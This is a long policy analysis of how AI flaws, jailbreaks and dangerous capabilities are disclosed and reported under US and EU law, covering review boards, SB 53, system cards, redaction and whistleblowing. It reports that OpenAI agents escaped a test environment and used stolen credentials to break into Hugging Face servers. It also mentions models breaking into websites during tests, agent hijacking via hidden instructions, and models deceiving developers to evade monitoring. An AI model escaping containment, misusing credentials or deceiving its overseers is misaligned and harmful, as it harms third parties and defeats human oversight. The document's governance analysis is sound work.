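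The hijacking flaw most resembles an ordinary software flaw, and the existing process could handle it. The case for keeping a jailbreak of an American model secret is usually weak, because an agency can often ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards. There could be an exception when the developer refuses. Anthropic has refused the military some uses of its models, and a jailbreak might offer a way around that refusal. No public evidence suggests that an agency has tried this. If an agency wants to keep a jailbreak secret for this purpose, a board should treat that as a reason to tell the developer, because a government that wants to override a company's terms can do so openly through Congress or the courts.

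Monitoring how a flaw is being misused is a better reason to delay disclosure, but the developer holds the records officials would need, so they would have to tell it about the flaw anyway. Deciding when to warn other developers and the public is harder.

Telling the developer about a dangerous capability does little, because the developer can't patch the model and may have taken part in the test. The board would therefore decide who else should know. For example, it might tell hospitals and laboratories about a biological capability while keeping the test results secret, much as the VEP lets its board inform selected organisations. An annual review would stop temporary secrecy from becoming permanent by neglect. The board should also reconsider its decision as soon as a comparable model becomes free to download.

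Copying the VEP's exemptions would defeat the purpose of the review board. The executive order promises developers non-disclosure terms in return for early access to their models. If findings made under those terms were exempt, as purchased flaws are under the VEP, the board might never see the most important results of government testing.

The board's membership would also need to change. CAISI could judge how well safeguards work, the health department could represent those who would have to respond to a biological attack, and CISA could represent the operators of power grids and water systems. The board would need the NSA's expertise, but the NSA shouldn't run the secretariat because it also decides which models are covered and may want to use their capabilities. Developers could give evidence but not vote, since they would have an interest in hiding their own models' weaknesses and publicising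 their rivals'.

Civil liberties groups objected that nobody on the original VEP board represented the public. An AI board could include an independent advocate with a security clearance, whose job would be to argue for disclosure. Similarly, Congress lets the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance appoint outside experts to argue before it. The board could also publish how many findings it reviewed, how many it kept secret and for how long, none of which would help anyone carry out an attack.

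## What should be published when a test finds a dangerous capability?

Without such a review board, developers mostly decide for themselves what the public learns about a dangerous capability. California and the European Union limit that choice by requiring developers to publish certain documents whenever they release an advanced model, even if nothing has gone wrong. Other rules, with deadlines, apply after a serious incident.

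### What a test result gives away

A developer can't wait for a fix before publishing a test result, because nobody can patch a dangerous capability. Even if the published result omits instructions, it can help an attacker by identifying a model worth jailbreaking or stealing.

In August 2026, Anthropic revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2, and objected that Anthropic's security measures treat attacks by nation states as out of scope. A foreign intelligence agency can learn from this that there is a valuable target and roughly how well Anthropic guards it. But such an agency probably already assumes that leading companies have better models than they sell, while the public had no other way to learn about Model 2.

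As with other findings, a developer can publish how serious a capability is more safely than it can publish the test questions or the model's best answers.

### California's law

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and a transparency report, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

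The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk and how it uses outside testers. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The company must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

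A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It then has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

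The duty to explain redactions has a large gap. Because the law requires only summaries of test results, a company can leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything. It then doesn't have to explain the omission, unless leaving the detail out makes the summary misleading.

The law also doesn't require the company to send the unredacted report to the state, so officials normally see the same version as everyone else. The attorney general can sue over a violation, but would first need a reason to suspect one. The maximum penalty is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the threshold. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

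They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally. Instead, the company sends confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This avoids alerting thieves to the models, but it means SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to tell the public about Model 2.

Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact applies only to published documents. A confidential filing might therefore have to include information that the developer has promised a supplier to keep secret.

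SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In September 2026, Anthropic still listed SB 53 and the EU code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

### The EU's two versions

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, officials receive more information than the public. A developer that signs the code gives a full report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models (*Safety and Security Chapter*, European Commission, 2025). The developer publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

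The European Commission says the chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, including by demanding information or access to a model, or ordering a recall.

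| Document | When it is due | Who gets the full version | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California framework | Reviewed every year | Nobody outside the company, as a rule | The framework, with any redactions |
| California transparency report | By the model's release | Nobody outside the company, as a rule | Summaries of risk assessments, with any redactions |
| California internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
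| EU model report | When the model goes on the EU market | AI Office | A summary, where necessary |

The EU approach is better for checking redactions, because a regulator can compare the full and redacted versions. But California's is stricter about publication, since it requires a report for every new frontier model, whether or not the company thinks the public needs one. A company that releases a model in both places may have to meet both requirements, in which case the public would get a report and a regulator could check whether it is fair.

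### What recent system cards disclose

Developers usually meet California's reporting duty with a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards. Some cards discuss weapons risks openly. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

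The card for Mythos 5.2, published in November, included detailed results, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, participants used the model on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above three out of ten for feasibility.

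A health ministry can learn from these figures that the model saves skilled people a lot of time but still makes serious mistakes. The figures are of little use to an attacker, partly because bacteriophages don't infect people. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic didn't say what result would have crossed its next danger threshold. Without that, readers can see the numbers rising but can't predict when the company would act. Expert judgement may be hard to reduce to one number, but Anthropic could at least describe a result that would have changed its decision, and doing so would hardly help an attacker.

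Anthropic also publishes separate reports on the risks of its models, and it withholds more from these. One entry in the contents list of its February 2026 *Risk Report* reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't even tell what the appendix is about. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Readers couldn't tell from this statement which reason applied to which passage.

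The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, is more demanding. The company promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of a risk report and to try to give a brief reason for each. Those reasons may include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy.

### Does redaction hide embarrassment as well as danger?

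Redaction can hide more than dangerous information, since both SB 53 and Anthropic's policy also allow it for commercial secrets. It is harder to show that companies use it to avoid embarrassment.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is evidence against the simplest version of that claim. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's admission that, for eleven months, its filters against biological weapons had not covered the systems outside workers use to rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and the setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging of suspicious conversations.

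When Anthropic later searched the conversations, it found 62 high-risk transcripts that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read them and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also said that its February report had overlooked these systems, and raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It published all this even though it was embarrassing.

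But Anthropic redacted one other incident in full. Before publication, Anthropic had given a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked the model to check the draft for omissions and excessive redactions. The model judged the redacted incident to be among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. It wrote that Anthropic could have published a less specific account, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair.

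The auditor was Anthropic's own model and its review took 24 minutes, which are both reasons for caution. But Anthropic had little reason to publish an unfounded complaint about itself, so the model's comments are decent evidence that the company redacted more than safety required. The comments don't show why it did so. Anthropic may have been protecting another company or a weakness it hadn't fixed.

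The failures Anthropic disclosed don't show whether it left out worse ones, because a company hiding its worst mistake might still publish lesser ones. Mowshowitz thought well of the report on the assumption that Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst failures.

An outsider who has read the full text can better judge the redactions. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, then comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any hidden material matters to their disagreements with the report. But Anthropic has to arrange such a review only when a report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and is too heavily redacted for readers to assess its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also demand a review. According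 to The Next Web, it hadn't done so for the August report.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of Anthropic's earlier reports. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that, for a previous review, it saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. Anthropic (2025) says it also asked METR to comment on the redactions in a 2025 pilot report.

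In the February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence, and some of its sharpest criticism was of Anthropic's reasoning. It found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and poorly worded to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A company can therefore give the public a misleading picture without redacting anything, so a reviewer needs the underlying data as well as the redacted passages.

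Companies also leave incidents out of their reports because they don't know about them. Anthropic had searched its records for cases in which its models broke into real websites during cybersecurity tests, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a set the search had missed, which led it to a fourth case, according to Anthropic (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

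Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic because it publishes so much. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards, but this doesn't show that rivals have had fewer failures.

### Warning defenders before the public

A public report warns hospitals and attackers on the same day. O'Brien and colleagues' 2024 proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, would give defenders a head start. "Dual-use" here means that a capability can help both attackers and defenders. The process would have three steps:

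1. Whoever finds evidence of a dangerous capability sends it to a coordinator inside the US government. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
2. The coordinator passes the important ones to defenders, including working groups of government agencies with a lead agency for each.
3. The defenders analyse the capability and prepare for it before the public hears about it.

O'Brien and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. In one, a developer finds before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and works with the government to use that capability to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, someone improves an open-source biological design tool to the point where it gives real help in designing pathogens, and the government tracks the technology and gradually develops countermeasures. A head start is worth more in the cyber example, because the developer still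 controls the model.

The proposal depends on people agreeing about what to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought the existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, or stay silent if they weren't sure the law would protect them. Under the proposal, the US standards agency NIST or a non-governmental body would therefore develop a common language for reports. Congress would also fund government testing and appoint the coordinator.

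Since then, the United States has built some parts of this system separately and lost another. The compulsory reporting that O'Brien and colleagues hoped to strengthen came from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Project Glasswing resembles their cyber example, except that Anthropic chose the defenders. Gold Eagle is a government clearinghouse, but it handles flaws in code. The June 2026 executive order offers officials early access to powerful models, but they haven't released the framework's details, so outsiders can't tell whether test results reach the people who would have to respond.

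The gap seems widest in biology. None of these arrangements publicly commits anyone to warn hospitals or public-health laboratories before a finding appears in a system card. Such a warning would be worth the risk of a leak only if the recipients could use the extra weeks, for example to stock tests or treatments.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators depend on a company's staff to tell them what to look for. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely staff may do that.

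In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

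In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) describes the researchers' side of the dispute, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job, and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

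OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It cited a breach of trust and violations of clear policies on sensitive information, but didn't say what the researchers had shared.

These accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could have assigned Korbak to talk to METR and still forbidden him to send certain documents. A company has good reasons to control such material, which might describe an unfixed weakness or another company's systems. But outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair without knowing what kind of information was involved and whether METR needed it for its investigation. OpenAI could disclose both without revealing the information itself.

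The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever was right about the dismissals, an employee who is unsure what they are allowed to disclose may tell an evaluator only what a manager has approved. The evaluator may then miss what the company has overlooked or would prefer to hide.

### What whistleblower law protects

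SB 53 bars the developers it covers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or using contracts to silence them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

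That list doesn't include METR or journalists. Even if everything the three researchers say is true, this law probably didn't protect their conversations with METR. It could apply if they had also raised a serious danger with a manager and OpenAI had fired them partly for doing so, but neither side has publicly described the case that way.

Employees who do qualify have fairly strong protection. An employee who sues only has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can temporarily halt the retaliation, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

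SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing it. That looks like a mistake, because the people best placed to notice Anthropic's eleven months without filters were outside workers using the unfiltered models.

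Legislators could also add independent evaluators to the list of protected recipients. An evaluator is more likely than a prosecutor to understand a technical warning, and often already has access to confidential material. But it may be easier to hack than a government agency, and a company needs some control over who sends its secrets elsewhere. The protection could therefore cover only information that is relevant to a review the company commissioned and is sent to a named contact at the evaluator. It could also exclude model files and working attacks. A company could write the same terms into its contract with the evaluator without waiting for a new law.

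## Which laws require a report, to whom and how fast?

A company can largely choose what it tells an evaluator, but it must report certain events to the authorities, sometimes within a day. Legislators wrote most of these laws with hacked computers, leaked personal data or large-scale disasters in mind. Whether a company must report a jailbreak usually depends on whether a good-faith tester has merely told the developer about it, someone has used it maliciously, or that use has contributed to actual harm.

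| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Do users or the public hear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An attacker exploits a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Affected users do; authorities can also inform the public of an incident |
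| EU AI Act: most advanced general-purpose models | A serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No general duty |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | A serious incident | Market regulator where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure | No general duty |
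| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours, where feasible | Affected people do, if the risk to them is high |
| EU network security law (NIS2) | A significant incident at a covered organisation | National response team or regulator | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Customers do, where appropriate |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only through anonymised yearly summaries |
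| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No direct notice |
| US securities rule | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days after the company judges it material | Yes, the report is public |
| US critical-infrastructure law | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom, once the final rule takes effect | No |
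| US consumer-protection law | A misleading claim | Nobody | None | Only if the company corrects the claim |

### The Cyber Resilience Act, hour by hour

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other rules. A manufacturer has to report any flaw in its product that it knows attackers are exploiting, in three stages:

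1. Within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, it sends an early warning. Where it can, it lists the EU countries in which it knows the product is on sale.
2. Within 72 hours of learning about it, the manufacturer describes in general terms the flaw, how attackers are using it, what it has done and what users can do. It also indicates how sensitive this information is.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it sends a final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the remedy, and any attacker it has information about.

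Suppose a company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December that criminals are using a flaw in its software. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If a patch comes out on 20 December, the final report is due by 3 January. NCSC Ireland, the Irish cybersecurity agency, tells companies in its guidance *EU Cyber Resilience Act* not to delay the early warning for a deep technical analysis.

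The last deadline falls 14 days after a remedy becomes available, so it never arrives if nobody can fix or reduce the problem, although the authorities can still ask for progress reports. This gap is minor for ordinary software but larger for a model that people have already downloaded.

The manufacturer must also report a severe incident, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into its software updates. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

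All these reports go through one online platform run by ENISA. They reach ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale and gives market regulators the information they need. It can delay sharing a report if wider circulation would be dangerous.

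The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users, about the flaw or incident and any steps they can take to protect themselves. The act sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRT can tell users itself. For severe incidents, the CSIRT can also inform the public or order the manufacturer to do so. ENISA adds a flaw to a public European database only once a remedy exists and the manufacturer agrees.

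The duty covers products already on the market and, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. A company doesn't have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September, but it must report an attack it first learns of after that date, even if the flaw is old.

Nobody has to report a flaw to the authorities just because it exists. The act's preamble says that flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. Anyone may report one voluntarily, but ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* stated in October that the platform would accept voluntary reports only in "a future phase". If an outsider reports active exploitation to a CSIRT, the CSIRT has to inform the manufacturer without undue delay, which could start the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline.

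### Is a jailbreak an exploited vulnerability?

Which laws apply depends partly on how people access the model. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's final guidance treats an app installed on a phone as a covered product, but not a service used only through a web browser, unless that service supports a covered product.

The act also covers a manufacturer's own servers if its app needs them to work. An AI developer's phone app wouldn't work without the developer's hosted model, so the model probably falls within the act. If a bank builds an app on another company's model, that model may fall outside the act, which excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. A criminal could use the same jailbreak through both apps, and the act might cover only its use through the developer's app.

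It is harder to say whether a jailbreak is the kind of flaw that must be reported. Under the legal definition that ENISA quotes, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is good evidence that an attacker has used it "without permission of the system owner". A developer could argue that a jailbreaker is a customer using their own account and has not broken into anything. A regulator could reply that the developer owns the system and that its terms forbid jailbreaking.

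The preamble partly supports each side. It says active exploitation involves a "security breach", and its example, a weakness in how a product identifies users, sounds like an ordinary break-in. But it also says the breach may affect "any other natural or legal persons", so the victim doesn't have to be a user.

The developer's reading seems more natural when someone extracts instructions for a biological weapon, because the product's own security is intact. It is weaker when outsiders hijack an AI agent through hidden instructions and steal its user's files, because that is a security breach in the ordinary sense. In that case the developer should assume it has 24 hours to report. The Commission could settle the harder case of weapon instructions by saying whether safeguards against misuse count as security functions.

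Even if the act covers a jailbreak, the notice it requires for users would do little for most victims. Someone who installed a chatbot can't protect a stranger whom another customer is planning to attack. The report to national response teams would be more useful, especially if it described what attackers were using the model to do.

From 11 December 2027, the act will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product to tell whoever makes or maintains that component, even if nobody has exploited the flaw. A company that ships a product containing someone else's model might have to report a jailbreak to the model's developer, if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability at all. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the manufacturer can skip this report if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows.

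The duty to notify the authorities falls on whoever sells the product, so it doesn't require Anthropic to report the thousands of flaws its models have found in other people's software. Many volunteer open-source projects are also exempt. Stewards, the act's term for organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use, must start reporting in December 2027.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

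The EU's AI Act is concerned with what an AI system does to people, so it avoids the argument about break-ins. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
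- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" can extend the definition to harm caused with a jailbreak. If a criminal uses one to plan a poisoning and someone dies, the developer can't easily argue that the death falls outside the definition just because a person carried out the attack.

Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the law's term for the most capable ones, must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets fixed deadlines for developers that have signed it. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

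The category of cybersecurity breaches includes the theft of a model's files, and could include an attack that a jailbroken model helped carry out. The code requires a report when a developer reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even without proof. It also points developers to places where they might learn of incidents, such as news reports, research papers and social media, which makes it harder for a company to avoid reporting by not looking.

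A known jailbreak that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident. But a developer that has signed the code must revise its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could easily provide those grounds if the case relied on safeguards that the jailbreak defeats. The AI Office would then receive the revised report. Of the EU rules covered here, this one comes closest to requiring a developer to report a jailbreak before anyone misuses it, though the developer is the first to judge whether its case still holds.

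High-risk AI systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and medical devices. Their providers must report a serious incident to the market regulator in the country where it happened, as soon as they establish that the system caused it or probably did. They have at most 15 days after learning of the incident, and less time for the most serious cases.

A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, so these rules would rarely apply to a weapons jailbreak. They could apply if, for example, someone manipulated a medical system into giving a patient dangerous advice. In June 2026, the EU adopted amendments that postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so this duty will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

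### Leaked data and failing services

The GDPR applies when a security breach exposes, alters or destroys personal data. The organisation responsible for the data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. If contacting them individually would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

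These rules fit cases where a chatbot leaks conversations. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats. A jailbreak that gets a model to reveal another customer's records would also count as a breach, but one that produces instructions for explosives would not, however dangerous the instructions. The flaws that US government testers found in ChatGPT Agent could have exposed personal data. But a flaw alone is not a breach, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report under this law unless someone had used the flaws to reach another person's data.

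A company that provides a model to business customers often only processes data on their behalf. It must then tell the customer of a breach without undue delay, and the customer must notify the authority. A hospital using an AI service would therefore depend on its supplier to learn of a breach that the hospital must report.

NIS2 applies to organisations in important sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing. They must report incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption to their services, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others. Where appropriate, they must also tell their users.

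NIS2 may apply to the browser-only chatbots that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out, because the Act's preamble says that NIS2 covers software delivered as a cloud service. But NIS2 defines an incident as something that compromises data or services. If a model helps one person write a computer virus while working normally for everyone, the developer can reasonably say that its service was not compromised. A power company shut down by that virus would have to report the incident.

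### Has the Digital Omnibus changed the deadlines?

One AI failure can require several reports in the EU. If an attacker hijacks an agent and steals medical records, reports could be due under the Cyber Resilience Act, the GDPR and NIS2 within the same three days. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify these reporting rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The EU had not adopted the package by early December 2026, so the existing deadlines still applied.

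The Commission wanted companies to report once, through a single entry point run by ENISA, which would pass the information to every authority entitled to it. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists six sets of reporting rules that the plan would affect, including those three. The Commission also proposed giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to the authority, and no longer requiring a report unless the breach poses a high risk to individuals.

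Several member states rejected the single entry point. Agence Europe reports that they thought it too complex and feared for national security and the security of information systems. Their security concern is reasonable, because a store of reports about unpatched flaws is an attractive target. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position. The governments want one entry point in each country and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

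Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks in the Parliament have paused because its largest group is split. The ENISA platform that opened in September handles only Cyber Resilience Act reports, so a company still has to file its GDPR and NIS2 reports separately.

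The software company SealMetrics describes the higher threshold for data breaches as if it were already law, and a business that relied on this could miss a legal deadline. The EU did adopt a separate omnibus on AI in June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists changes such as a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, but none to incident reporting.

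### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury;
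- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A jailbreak would normally have to be reported only if it led to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that helped someone kill five people probably wouldn't meet that threshold, though one death is enough under the EU's AI Act.

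California's rule on deceptive models requires some reports before anyone is hurt. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls, but doesn't have to report a user who gets around them with a jailbreak. The difference is reasonable because users jailbreak models constantly and most of the results are trivial. That reason is much weaker for a universal jailbreak of a model that can help make biological weapons.

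California must also give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state. It exempts these reports from public-records requests.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 defined incidents more broadly. It included a critical failure of technical controls, or unauthorised use of a model, if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A serious universal jailbreak could have met that test before anyone was hurt. Later amendments replaced the definition with one close to California's, so New York will get reports sooner than California does, but about fewer events than the original bill covered.

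### Investors and infrastructure

The SEC's rule applies to companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States. A company that suffers a cyber incident must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If so, the company has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact in a public filing. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

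The rule defines a cyber incident as an unauthorised event that jeopardises the company's information systems or the data in them. Most jailbreaks jeopardise neither. Even a data leak by a hijacked agent counts only if the consequences matter to investors, so a small leak at a very large company may never appear in a filing. A jailbreak could be extremely dangerous to the public without costing the developer much money.

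The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for its final rule, and operators have no duty to report under the act until that rule takes effect. The act mainly covers attacks on the operator's own systems. If someone used a jailbroken model to help write the ransomware that shut down a pipeline, the pipeline company would report the attack, probably without knowing that AI was involved.

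### When a safety claim becomes misleading

US consumer-protection law sets no deadline for reporting a jailbreak, but a company that has overstated its product's safety can face legal risk if it doesn't disclose one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions. States have similar laws.

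In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners, of making false claims about how well its products detect weapons. An AI developer could face a similar complaint if it advertised that its model could not help anyone build a weapon while knowing of a working universal jailbreak, even one that nobody had exploited.

The ban on deceptive claims is a weak substitute for a duty to report. Vague promises such as "industry-leading safety" are hard to disprove, and the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, who may care less about dangers to strangers than to themselves. A company can also avoid liability by saying very little. The law discourages false reassurance, but the jailbreak becomes known only if the company chooses to correct its claim.

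### One jailbreak, three stages

Suppose a researcher privately reports a universal jailbreak that gets a leading chatbot to help with cyberattacks. A month later, the developer finds that a criminal has used the jailbreak to write ransomware. The ransomware shuts down a European hospital, and a patient dies because treatment comes too late.

| Law | Only the researcher has used it | A criminal has used it | The hospital has shut down and a patient has died |
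|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No report | Disputed, even if the product is covered | Still disputed for the developer |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | No incident report, but a signatory may have to revise its model report | Probably no incident report until serious harm follows | Yes, if the developer links its model to the death |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | No | No, unless the chatbot is part of such a system | Same |
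| GDPR | No | No, unless it exposes personal data | The hospital reports if patients' data is affected |
| NIS2 | No | Probably not | The hospital reports |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | Not unless the harm is catastrophic |
| SEC rule | No | Rarely | Only if a listed company suffers a material cyber incident |
| US critical-infrastructure law | No | No | No; a covered American hospital would report once the rule takes effect |
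| US consumer-protection law | No report, but a false safety claim is risky | Same | Same |

At the first stage, no law in the table clearly requires the developer to report the jailbreak as an incident. At the second, the Cyber Resilience Act might. At the third, the hospital has to report the ransomware attack quickly but knows nothing about the jailbreak, and the developer that knows about it may not have heard of the attack. Unless someone connects the ransomware to the chatbot, the authorities could receive every report the law requires and still not learn that the model's safeguards had failed.

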